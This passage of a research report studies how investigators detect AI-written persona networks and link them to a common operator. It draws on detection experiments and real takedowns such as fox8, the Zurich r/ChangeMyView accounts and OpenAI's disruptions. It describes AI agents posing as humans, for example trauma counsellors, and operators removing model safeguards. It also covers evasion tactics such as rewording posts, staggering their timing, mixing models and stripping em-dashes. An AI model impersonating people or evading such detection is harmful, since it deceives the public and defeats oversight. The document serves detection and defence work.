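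*Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024) applies this measure to human and AI text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used it in *Model Equality Testing* to test whether two collections of text came from the same model. They had 13 models continue short passages from Wikipedia and compared about 250 continuations from each. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected every difference between models from different families. It detected about 75% of differences between some closely related Llama models.

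This test is hard to use on the forty accounts because it compares only texts that respond to the same prompt, and an investigator doesn't know the operator's prompts. Replies to the same public post would be the closest substitute. Another problem is that the test detects any difference between the collections, so it would probably separate the nurse from the trader because of their biographies, even if one model wrote for both.

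Failing to detect a difference also does not prove a common source. A test that misses a quarter of the differences between related models would miss many more with only a few posts per account.

### Finding groups among real channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran the most realistic test of group detection, hiding AI-written campaigns among up to 195 real Telegram channels. Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with posts promoting the campaign's story.

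Their detector pooled evidence across channels in three steps:

1. It counted the pairs of posts from two channels that were close in meaning and appeared within six hours of each other.
2. It divided that count by $\sqrt{n_i n_j}$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. Without this step, large news channels came out on top, because they all cover the same events.
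3. It gave each channel the sum of its five strongest links to others.

When each campaign channel promoted the story four times a day, the AUC was 1.00, even when half of them wrote in Russian and half in English. When the channels promoted a vaguer story once a day, each in its own voice, the AUC was 0.87. But on average the ten most suspicious channels included only 0.3 campaign channels, because some ordinary channels resembled each other even more closely than the campaign channels did.

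The detector caught eight of the ten campaign channels only by also flagging about 17% of the ordinary ones, or roughly 32 channels. It flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but channels that relay the same sources as the campaign clearly run a higher risk of being flagged.

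The cover posts weakened this detector because it looked for a shared message, and only one post in 11 carried it. A detector that looks for a shared model could use all 11, since the same model wrote the cover posts too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test this approach.

A successful campaign can also make it harder to say which channels belong to it. In the Telegram simulation, ordinary channels that followed campaign channels began to repeat the campaign's story in their own posts. In each run with a reworded campaign, 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels that the detector wrongly flagged had repeated the story.

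### Why people gain less from longer threads

Human readers seem to pool evidence much less well than software does. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people compared pairs of discussions about the same Reddit post, one written by real users and the other entirely by a single model. Both discussions had the same usernames, the same number of comments, and comments of about the same length.

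People mistook the AI discussion for the human one 39% of the time. They chose correctly in 56% of comparisons when Llama 3 70B had written the discussion and 66% when GPT-4o had. When each choice is between one AI item and one human item, the share of correct answers is equivalent to an AUC, so the readers' overall AUC was 0.61. The models were given a basic prompt and no personas, and current models are much more capable. Participants also knew that one discussion in each pair was artificial, whereas users of a real forum aren't told this.

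Bouleimen and colleagues showed people discussions of one to 16 comments and found that length had no significant effect overall, though they had expected longer discussions to be easier to judge. People did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but with 16 their accuracy was close to chance. If each comment were independent evidence and readers used all of it, someone who was right 58% of the time with one comment would be right 79% of the time with 16.

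Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that readers may lose focus in long threads. The comments are also not independent, because the model wrote each one with the earlier ones as input. Among the 58 people who did best, more than four in five said they had relied on style. About a fifth mentioned bland or overly agreeable commenters, and excessive agreement is easier to notice across a whole discussion than in a single comment.

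## Whether the same model means the same operator

Suppose pooling has shown for certain that the same model writes for both the retired nurse and the crypto trader. The rarer it is for unrelated operators to use the same model, the stronger the evidence that the two personas have a common operator.

### What a matching model adds to the odds

Bayes' rule compares how likely the match is with one operator and with two strangers:

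$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{one operator})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{two strangers})}$$

Suppose three models write for 50%, 30% and 20% of the AI accounts on a platform. Two unrelated AI accounts then use the same model with a probability of $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$. If each operator uses only one model, two accounts with the same operator always match, so a match is $1/0.38$, or about 2.6, times as likely for them as for unrelated accounts. If the odds that two accounts share an operator were 1 to 10,000, a match would raise them to only about 1 to 3,800.

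This assumes the investigator never misidentifies a model. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the other two models, the factor drops to about 1.9. A better classifier can raise it to at most 2.6.

Behaviour can change the odds much more. Suppose both accounts go quiet for the same three days, and that this happens in half of all pairs with a common operator but only one in 1,000 unrelated pairs. This multiplies the odds by 500. Suppose both accounts also link to the same obscure website, and that this happens in half of the pairs with a common operator but only 1% of unrelated pairs. This multiplies the odds by another 50.

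| Behavioural evidence | Odds without the model match | Odds with the model match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 3,800 |
| Same quiet days | 1 to 20 | 1 to 7.6 |
| Same quiet days and same website | 2.5 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |

In the last row, the model match raises the probability of a common operator from 71% to 87%. A match is far too weak to start a case, but it can strengthen one that other evidence has already brought close to even odds.

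Multiplying the factors is valid only if the clues are independent. Two bakeries might buy the same marketing software, which drafts their posts with one model and publishes them at nine every morning. Their model and timing would then both match because of the software, and an investigator who multiplied the two factors would count the shared software twice.

A model match is stronger evidence of a single operator when more accounts share it. If ten accounts all use a model with a 50% share, each account after the first doubles the odds that one operator runs them all rather than ten independent strangers, so the odds rise by a factor of 512. This holds only if the investigator did not choose the ten accounts because of their writing. The factor is also smaller if the accounts belong to friends who recommended the same assistant to one another.

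### Honest people who use the same model

Many people now let a model write or edit their posts. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how members of that Reddit forum manage their time, ran the Pangram detector on 100 posts from each year. Pangram flagged none of the posts from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025, of which it classified 7 as a mixture of human and AI writing. A support forum is an unlikely target for an influence campaign, so most of these posts probably came from ordinary members using an AI assistant.

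The web as a whole shows a similar rise. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It was highest, at 27.5%, on the sites with the fewest important links. These include the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, who may well use the same tools for social media.

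Suppose an operator runs 40 of a thousand accounts, and a fifth of the other 960 belong to people who write with a model. If half of those people use the operator's model, even a perfect detector for that model would flag 136 accounts, 96 of which belong to honest users.

Real detectors also flag writing by people who use no AI, and their error rates depend on the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues found that an open version of Pangram had fewer false positives than another detector on government and university sites but more on .com sites. They used pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, to estimate these errors and correct for them. Pangram flagged none of the 200 posts from 2020 and 2021 in *r/ADHD*, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 15,000 of every million human posts.

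### Matches that few strangers would share

When two accounts use the same model, the match multiplies the odds that they have the same operator by 1 divided by that model's share of AI accounts. If one AI account in a thousand uses the model, the match would multiply the odds by 1,000, raising them from 1:10,000 to 1:10. A fine-tuned model that only one operator had would be even stronger evidence, if the investigator could recognise it.

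Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, show how difficult that can be. They studied 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets for CopyCop, a pro-Russian influence network. Insikt Group, a team of security researchers, had attributed the articles to versions of Llama 3 that the operators ran themselves, probably including some altered so that they wouldn't refuse requests.

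To test this, Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the campaign's articles and a set of genuine press articles. Models tend to make fewer changes to AI-written text than to human text. All three suspected Llama versions changed the campaign's articles less than the genuine ones, as expected. But so did two models from the Mistral family, and the difference was largest for Mistral itself. The test therefore left both families as candidates, and anyone can download models from either.

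The operator's instructions left more specific evidence. On 50 of the 84 sites, the researchers found published fragments of instructions or other leftovers from the model, such as comments on its task. One article contained a complete checklist of ten editorial rules, which included condemning the French president and not mentioning other media. An unrelated user of Llama would have no reason to publish that list. (The count of 50 is approximate, because a language model searched for the leaks and nobody checked its results against human judgements.)

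Nearly 10% of the articles also shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the campaign, compared with 2.5% of the genuine press articles. Two accounts that reword the same source may well have the same operator, particularly if the source is obscure. But if the source is a news agency report, hundreds of independent outlets may have reworded it too.

Instructions can detectably affect a model's answers even when their text doesn't leak. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested this on four commercial models and eight kinds of task. For each task they wrote original instructions, a paraphrase of them, and unrelated instructions for a different task in the same field. They put the same questions to a model under each set and converted the answers to embeddings. Then they checked whether the paraphrase produced answers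 closer to the original's than the unrelated instructions did.

The AUC was 0.876 when the same model ran both sets of instructions and 0.725 when different models did. If the similarity scores form bell curves of equal width, about 24% of paraphrases on the same model and 7% on a different one would reach a similarity that only 1% of unrelated instructions reach. A similarity at that level would therefore multiply the odds of a paraphrase by about 24 and 7 respectively. Both factors are larger than the 2.6 for a matching model.

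The forty accounts are a harder case. Each paraphrase in the experiment gave the model the same job as the original, whereas forty biographies might share a template and differ in everything else. The researchers could also ask both versions the same questions, which is impossible with accounts that never reply. The method sometimes failed across models when answers were very short, and a change of style nearly removed the trace in one of two tasks. A shared template also doesn't prove a shared operator, because people copy and steal prompts. Chen and colleagues cite extraction attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time on commercial systems.

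Suppose two accounts give the same wrong starting date for a parking scheme. If the error comes from the model's weights, it adds no evidence of a common operator beyond the model match. If it comes from the operator's own briefing, unrelated operators are unlikely to repeat it. An investigator can check by asking the suspected model about the scheme many times. If the model never gives that date, the error probably came from somewhere else.

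Operators can weaken the evidence from a match by using several models. If an operator divides its accounts equally and at random between two models, half of its pairs of accounts will match, and the factor falls from 2.6 to 1.3. If the operator chooses models in the same proportions as everyone else, the factor is 1, and a match is no evidence of a shared operator. The evidence is also weaker when models resemble each other, because a detector that mistakes Kimi for Claude will match Claude accounts with unrelated Kimi accounts.

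### Account records

Katyal tested how well platform records separate bots from people, using 2,432 Twitter accounts that human reviewers had labelled. Of these, 43% were bots. One classifier used 24 facts about each account, such as its age, follower count, profile completeness and name structure. Another used 12 simple features of the biography and one post, such as length, links and hashtags. A third used both sets.

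| Evidence | AUC | People wrongly flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.830 | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| Account records | 0.977 | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| Both | 0.981 | 2.2% | 10.2% |

Adding text to the records barely changed the AUC. It reduced the number of people wrongly flagged from 14 to 9 out of 416, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

Katyal then edited the bots' posts so that their links, hashtags and capital letters resembled those in human posts. The text classifier's AUC on held-out accounts fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal replaced the text features directly with values drawn from human accounts, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The AUC of the classifier based on records stayed at 0.981, as expected.

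The comparison is biased towards account records, however. The text classifier saw only one post per account and mostly counted surface features. The fine-tuned detectors that Trokhymovych and colleagues tested on the fox8 botnet reached 0.94 to 0.99 by pooling an account's messages. The people in the Twitter data were also unusual, since 46% were verified, compared with 1% of the bots. The data date from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter sold verification. Today the operator could buy a badge for the nurse, and most real retired nurses wouldn't have one.

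### Patterns of behaviour

An account's behavior can be informative even when its profile looks ordinary. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. It estimated how likely each user was to start a thread, comment on one, reply to someone or wait, depending on how others had just responded to them. A classifier used these probabilities to separate the linked accounts from ordinary users.

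With full histories, the behavioural classifier had a median F1 score of 94.9%, averaged over the two groups, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that used text embeddings. After only three actions per account, the best behavioural method scored 91.4% and the text method 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas ordinary newcomers more often replied in existing discussions. An investigator might therefore notice suspicious behaviour long before an account has written enough for anyone to identify its model.

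Accounts run by the same operator did not all behave alike, though. Of the 99 accounts, 50 mostly started threads, 31 mostly commented on other people's threads, and 18 behaved more like ordinary users. The classifiers consistently missed three accounts. A search for accounts that behave like one known member of a network could therefore miss members with a different role.

Coordination networks are a more direct way to investigate whether accounts share an operator. An investigator links two accounts if they do the same thing suspiciously often, such as retweeting the same posts or posting at the same moments. A dense cluster of links suggests a group. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods with a new one on the fox8 botnet and 32 influence campaigns.

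Their method measures how much an account's behaviour changes from one session to the next. The software turns each action into a symbol, splits the sequence into sessions at long pauses, and compares each session with the one before. Accounts in the same campaign tended to show similar amounts of change.

| Evidence | F1, fox8 | Average F1, 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Same retweets | 0.99 | 0.53 |
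| Same posting times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The retweet method was nearly perfect on fox8 and some of the campaigns but scored zero on nine others, so success against one network is a poor guide to success against the next. The new method was more consistent, but its classifier learned from labelled members of the same campaign it was tested on, and half of the accounts in each test belonged to that campaign. The results show that it can find more members of a known network, which is easier than an investigator's task of discovering an unknown one among millions of accounts.

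### A test with known members

The labels in the Reddit data and the influence-campaign data came from platforms, so researchers can't tell how many campaign accounts the platforms missed. *TeleTwin* avoids this problem because Antonakaki and Ioannidis created its campaigns. Each fake channel copied the style of a real one and spread an invented story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers tested 20 types of campaign and generated each one three times.

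The table gives the AUC for separating ten campaign channels from the real ones, using different kinds of evidence.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Posting times | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
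| Reworded and spread out, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Vague story, reworded and spread out, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

Rewording the posts did not affect the evidence from posting times. Even if a campaign also spread its posts out over time, a shared link could still expose it. The 0.94 in the last row is less useful than it looks because only about one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

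The choice of detector also affected which real channels came under suspicion. At a setting that caught 80% of the campaign, a detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the June 2025 war and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The detector that compared meanings had flagged no Israeli channels when used to search for a quiet campaign. The percentages for Israeli channels are rough because there were so few. An investigator who used only one of these detectors could easily mistake its bias for a fact about one side of the conflict.

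Antonakaki and Ioannidis also found that a classifier could distinguish their simulated channels' posts from the same channels' real posts, with an AUC of 0.96. They suggest that writing style might therefore help expose AI-written campaigns in real data, but did not combine style with evidence of coordination. Style would help most where few honest channels use AI.

Text can also implicate people who merely believed a campaign, like the simulated channels that repeated its story. To distinguish them from the campaign's members, Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend examining account history, changes in a channel's position in the network, and the direction of influence.

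The campaign channels in this test had only two weeks of history, so account records might have exposed them immediately. Real operators often use older accounts.

### When operators vary their behaviour too

An operator who can vary text can also buy old accounts, take over real ones or change when they post. Schneider and colleagues simulated accounts that behaved like ordinary users at first and like Russian trolls later. When the ordinary period made up a tenth of the history, the behavioural classifier scored 90.1% and the text classifier 88.1%. When it made up half, they scored 86.1% and 86.6%, and the behavioural classifier's results became more variable. Text may therefore add most to detection when an account's earlier activity hides its present use.

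A takeover can also create new evidence. Katyal gives the example of an account that posts about a hobby for six years and then posts coordinated political messages for six weeks. The sudden change looks abnormal even though the account's age and followers look normal. Ariyarathne and colleagues built their method to exploit such changes. People's interests also change without a takeover, so a sudden turn to politics is weak evidence alone, but it is stronger if ten accounts make the same turn in the same week.

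Suppose three detectors, based on text, account records and posting times, each miss 40% of an operator's accounts. If the misses are independent, only 6.4% of the accounts escape all three. But an operator who disguises one trait carefully will probably disguise the others too, and in the worst case the same 40% escape all three. If each detector also wrongly flags 1% of people and any single flag is enough for an accusation, up to 3% of people could be wrongly accused. Combining the evidence as odds reduces this risk, because a weak clue such as a matching model cannot lead to an accusation by itself.

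Schneider and colleagues recommend combining behavioural evidence with text and sending uncertain cases to a human analyst instead of acting on them automatically. None of these experiments tested whether adding a model signature to behavioural evidence helps link accounts run by one operator.

Disguising several traits at once can also make a campaign less effective. In *TeleTwin*, the campaigns that were hardest to find posted their story once a day instead of four times.

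## How real networks of AI personas were found

Investigators of real networks often start with one odd post or a tip from another company and have to work out the rest, unlike researchers who plant their own campaigns. In most public cases, operators' mistakes, company records and behaviour exposed the network, and similarities in the personas' writing helped little.

### Refusals that exposed fox8

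When ChatGPT refused a request in 2023, its reply often contained the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. The phrase alone was weak evidence that an account was a bot, because in a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

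Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was fox8.news. All three sites had been registered within two days of each other and shared an IP address. Yang and Menczer collected the accounts that linked to them and called this group of 1,140 the fox8 botnet. The refusals showed that a model was involved, but the shared links distinguished the botnet from the thousands of unconnected people who had posted the same words.

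The fox8 accounts also behaved alike. Each had about 14 followers inside the botnet, and that number varied much less than follower counts usually do. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as two other accounts from the same search. The fox8 accounts also had similar mixes of original tweets, replies and retweets, whereas people's mixes varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program chose each account's next action using fixed probabilities.

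The detectors of the time failed. Botometer, which rates whole accounts, scored nearly all the bots as human. GPTZero gave probabilities near zero even to the leaked refusals. OpenAI's own text classifier did better, with an average score of 57.7 for the bots and 48.6 for people on a scale from 0 to 100. At the best threshold, 52.7, its F1 score was 0.84. That sounds respectable, but if the scores follow bell curves, this threshold catches 97% of the bots and also flags 34% of people. When Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. (Newer detectors do far better on fox8 when they pool each account's messages.)

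The classifier's scores are weak evidence that the personas were alike. The bots' average scores had a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 9.7 for people. A shared model could cause this similarity, but so could shared prompts or a shared focus on cryptocurrency. Nobody used this similarity to find the botnet.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The released archive contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. Some accounts falsely claimed to be trauma counsellors, for example. Software tailored replies to the age, gender and politics it inferred from a user's earlier posts.

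The accounts were found because the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, not because of the accounts' writing. The moderators told the public on 26 April, and Reddit then banned the accounts.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, looked for habits across the archive, using a Llama model to label every comment.

| Habit | Share of comments |
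|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93.3% |
| Conceding a point or agreeing in part | 72.6% |
| Citing an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Claiming personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claiming an identity, such as a profession | 42.9% |

The comments were also similar in length, with half between 200 and 256 words. Earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum found that most contained no claim to authority, and that agreement was about as common as disagreement. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore describe the differences as the covert accounts' "discursive signature". They did not compare the comments with human replies in the same threads, so some of the differences could come from the choice of threads.

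The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds, so these habits can't be attributed to a single model. The archive doesn't record which model wrote which comment, so nobody can test whether the habits were stronger in some models than in others.

The accounts may also have resembled each other because of how the researchers selected comments. For each post, their software generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the winner through a tournament. If that model tended to pick firm rebuttals with citations, it would have done so whichever model wrote them. The likeness would then have come from the operator's set-up, and it might have linked the accounts even though several models wrote the text. But an investigator would have needed to know what to look for. The average account posted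 46 comments and would have disagreed with someone in about 43 of them, which a stubborn human regular could easily do too.

### What a provider's records show

If the operator of the forty accounts uses ChatGPT, OpenAI can find the nurse's post, the trader's post and the instructions for both in one customer's records, so it doesn't have to infer a connection from the posts' style.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes how investigators linked social media posts to banned ChatGPT accounts connected to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had generated seven tweets with a single prompt. The investigators searched the web for the exact wording and found six of them, each on a different X account. They also matched four Telegram posts on four accounts to another batch. None of the accounts that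 posted this material declared any connection to Rybar.

The investigators compared each of the six tweets with its own copy in OpenAI's records, so the tweets did not have to resemble one another. Asking the model for more variety would have made the tweets harder to link by style, but every version would still have been in the records. One account had more than 600,000 followers and another had 827, so a detector that compared profiles might never have grouped the accounts.

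Such a match is far stronger evidence than the use of the same model. But it links the texts to one source, not necessarily the accounts to one owner. OpenAI could not establish how the tweets reached the accounts, which also seem to have posted material that its models had not written. Rybar could have been supplying text to accounts that other people ran. In its description of the case, OpenAI also doesn't explain what first drew attention to the ChatGPT users.

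In 2026, OpenAI reported other operations for which its own records were only part of the evidence. The February report covers two, which the company named No Bell and Trolling Stone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark.

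| Operation | In the ChatGPT records | Outside the records |
|---|---|---|
| No Bell | Articles and posts about Africa, with a manager's feedback in Russian | A lead from Meta; Facebook pages with administrators in Russia and Ukraine |
| Trolling Stone | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader; instructions on how often to post | Facebook pages created on two consecutive days and run from several countries |
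| International Burke Institute | Russian prompts for posts promoting the institute | A website on which 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies |
| Bogus Bylines | Edited articles and email pitches for seven invented journalists | One journalist's social media account located in Iran |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports on the operation's progress | A research centre in Latin America with real employees |

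In several of these cases, the platforms' location data contradicted the personas. One of the seven journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelancer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), Instagram listed his account as based in Iran, and X showed that he was using an Android app from West Asia. This mismatch would have been equally revealing if a person had written the persona's text.

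Dark Clark is the clearest case in which an AI-text detector would have been of little use. Its operators tricked local people into working for the research centre, and those employees produced most of its original content. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KIOS that this shortcut "helped get them caught".

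Reports to superiors have a weakness as evidence, because the people who write them want to impress. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. A provider's records are therefore reliable about what a customer asked for and received, but much less reliable about what the customer did with it.

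Some operators also tried to make the text look less like AI writing. In both No Bell and Trolling Stone, OpenAI found published articles from which someone had removed ChatGPT's em-dashes, which readers associate with AI. In one article on a Ghanaian website, this left a garbled sentence. OpenAI could still identify the text because the rest of the wording closely matched its own copy.

An article on the Burke Institute's website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the "traffic-light coalition", and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI, whose models had not written the article, attributes the mistake to machine translation. Unlike an error that comes from a model's weights, this one gives investigators a clue to the author's language, but they can't use it to tell one Russian speaker from another.

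Other providers have similar evidence. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor of a Russian state outlet who used it to produce articles in bulk.

### X's network of 200,000 accounts

Platforms and providers can sometimes compare their findings. In August 2026, X said it had found a network of 200,000 accounts while investigating suspected inauthentic accounts from China. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that 200 of the accounts had posted text, images and comic strips about AI data centres, including the claim that the centres raise household electricity prices.

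Some of the pictures that X released matched illustrations in a report that OpenAI had published two months earlier about ChatGPT users who were probably in China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators with similar targets who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students, mothers and investors. The identical pictures helped to connect the two investigations, but older detectors of copied material could also have found them.

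The pictures can link only the accounts that posted them. The data-centre accounts make up 0.1% of the network, and X did not reveal what the other 199,800 were posting or release a list of accounts. Outsiders therefore can't check whether all 200,000 have the same operator or whether their writing has anything in common.

### When the model runs on the operator's own hardware

An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no such records with the developer, because the prompts and posts never pass through its servers. (If the operator rents computing power from a hosting company, that company may hold some records.)

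One case in OpenAI's February report falls between the two situations. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and experiments with locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

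OpenAI had no record of the posts, so its investigators could not search for their wording. The only search term they had was a rare Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which appeared in the progress report that the user had asked OpenAI's model to polish. They searched for it and found small numbers of matching posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, many from accounts created in late October.

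By September 2026, other operators had gone much further with open-weight models. A New York Times story, republished elsewhere as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had run campaigns in which AI agents handled every stage. US officials and security researchers told the paper that hundreds of agents based on Chinese open-weight models had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, written the posts and coordinated the messages with little human involvement. They traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

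In most of these cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse. Without refusals, detectors lose the clue that exposed fox8, as Yang and Menczer had predicted in 2023. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that no company can shut down a model that runs on private hardware.

Platforms still have their own account records, whichever model writes the posts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that the company removes influence networks for deceptive behaviour, not for what they post. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Meta found an earlier Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages through coordinated behaviour and links to operations the company already knew about.

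There is much less public evidence about the autonomous campaigns. The Times story calls them crude but doesn't explain which traits exposed them. It describes an Iranian network with nearly 80,000 followers, whose accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and shared memes against the Republican Party. This sounds like the network in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), which had four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts. But Meta told Axios only that the operators had used AI for some of the content, such as memes. If the two reports describe the same network, either they differ on how much of it was autonomous or Meta saw only part of it.

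Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, denied running an influence campaign and described the activity as a research experiment on how people might misuse models with weak safeguards. ynet's *The "Bot Armies" of Iran and China* (2026), an article in Hebrew, reports his account that the company bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that agents running on DeepSeek used about 1,000 of them. The Times's source had said the agents created thousands of accounts. Meta called the activity an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and said its automated systems had removed most of them.

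Sellek says the model itself chose the topics and wrote the texts. The accounts commented on the coming Israeli election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Such a network would be hard to detect by looking for a shared message, because its members contradict one another. Looking for signs that the same model wrote the texts might work better.

IntelEye knows which accounts it ran. If it or the platforms released those accounts' posts, researchers could compare one operator's accounts with those of unrelated users of the same model.

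### The networks nobody caught

These networks are known because someone found them or admitted to running them. Suppose 100 operators are careless and 100 are careful, and investigators catch 60 of the careless ones and 5 of the careful ones. Careless operators then make up 92% of the known cases but only half of all operators. Anyone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that operators of AI personas usually make obvious mistakes.

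This bias is visible within a single network, fox8. The original search returned 9,112 accounts, and removing the 1,140 fox8 accounts leaves the 7,972 that Yang and Menczer used for comparison. Every known member of the botnet had therefore posted the phrase they searched for, and any member that never posted it is missing. The sample of 100 accounts suggests that about 24% of the 9,112, or nearly 2,200, were bots. If so, roughly a thousand bots were outside fox8, although the small sample makes this estimate very rough.

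How a network is found also affects which models appear in the known cases. OpenAI finds operators who use ChatGPT, so its reports can't show how common ChatGPT is among all operators. Independent researchers could once correct for some of this by searching a platform themselves, as Yang and Menczer did, but Menczer wrote in Salon that researchers no longer have access to the necessary data.

For the same reason, these cases are weak evidence against detecting personas by their similarity to one another. Investigators with a provider's records didn't need to compare writing styles, and the tools available to Yang and Menczer in 2023 were poor. Other clues were enough to catch these networks, but the cases can't show whether a model signature would have exposed any of the networks that investigators missed.

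Ecologists estimate the size of a hidden population by catching animals twice, and the same method could in principle count hidden networks. Suppose a platform finds 50 networks, a provider finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The platform has found half of the provider's networks. If it finds half of all networks, the total is 100, and 40 of them are on neither list:

$$N\approx\frac{50\times20}{10}=100$$

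The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a network more likely to be on the other. But careless operators are easier for everyone to catch, and companies tip one another off, as Meta did with No Bell. Both make the overlap between the lists larger and the estimate too low. The provider also can't see networks that run on open-weight models, which causes a further error if the platform catches a smaller share of them than of other networks.

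The Zurich accounts are the only ones here whose exposure didn't depend on someone detecting them. They took part in more than 1,500 discussions over four months, and the public learned about them only because the people who ran them told the moderators.
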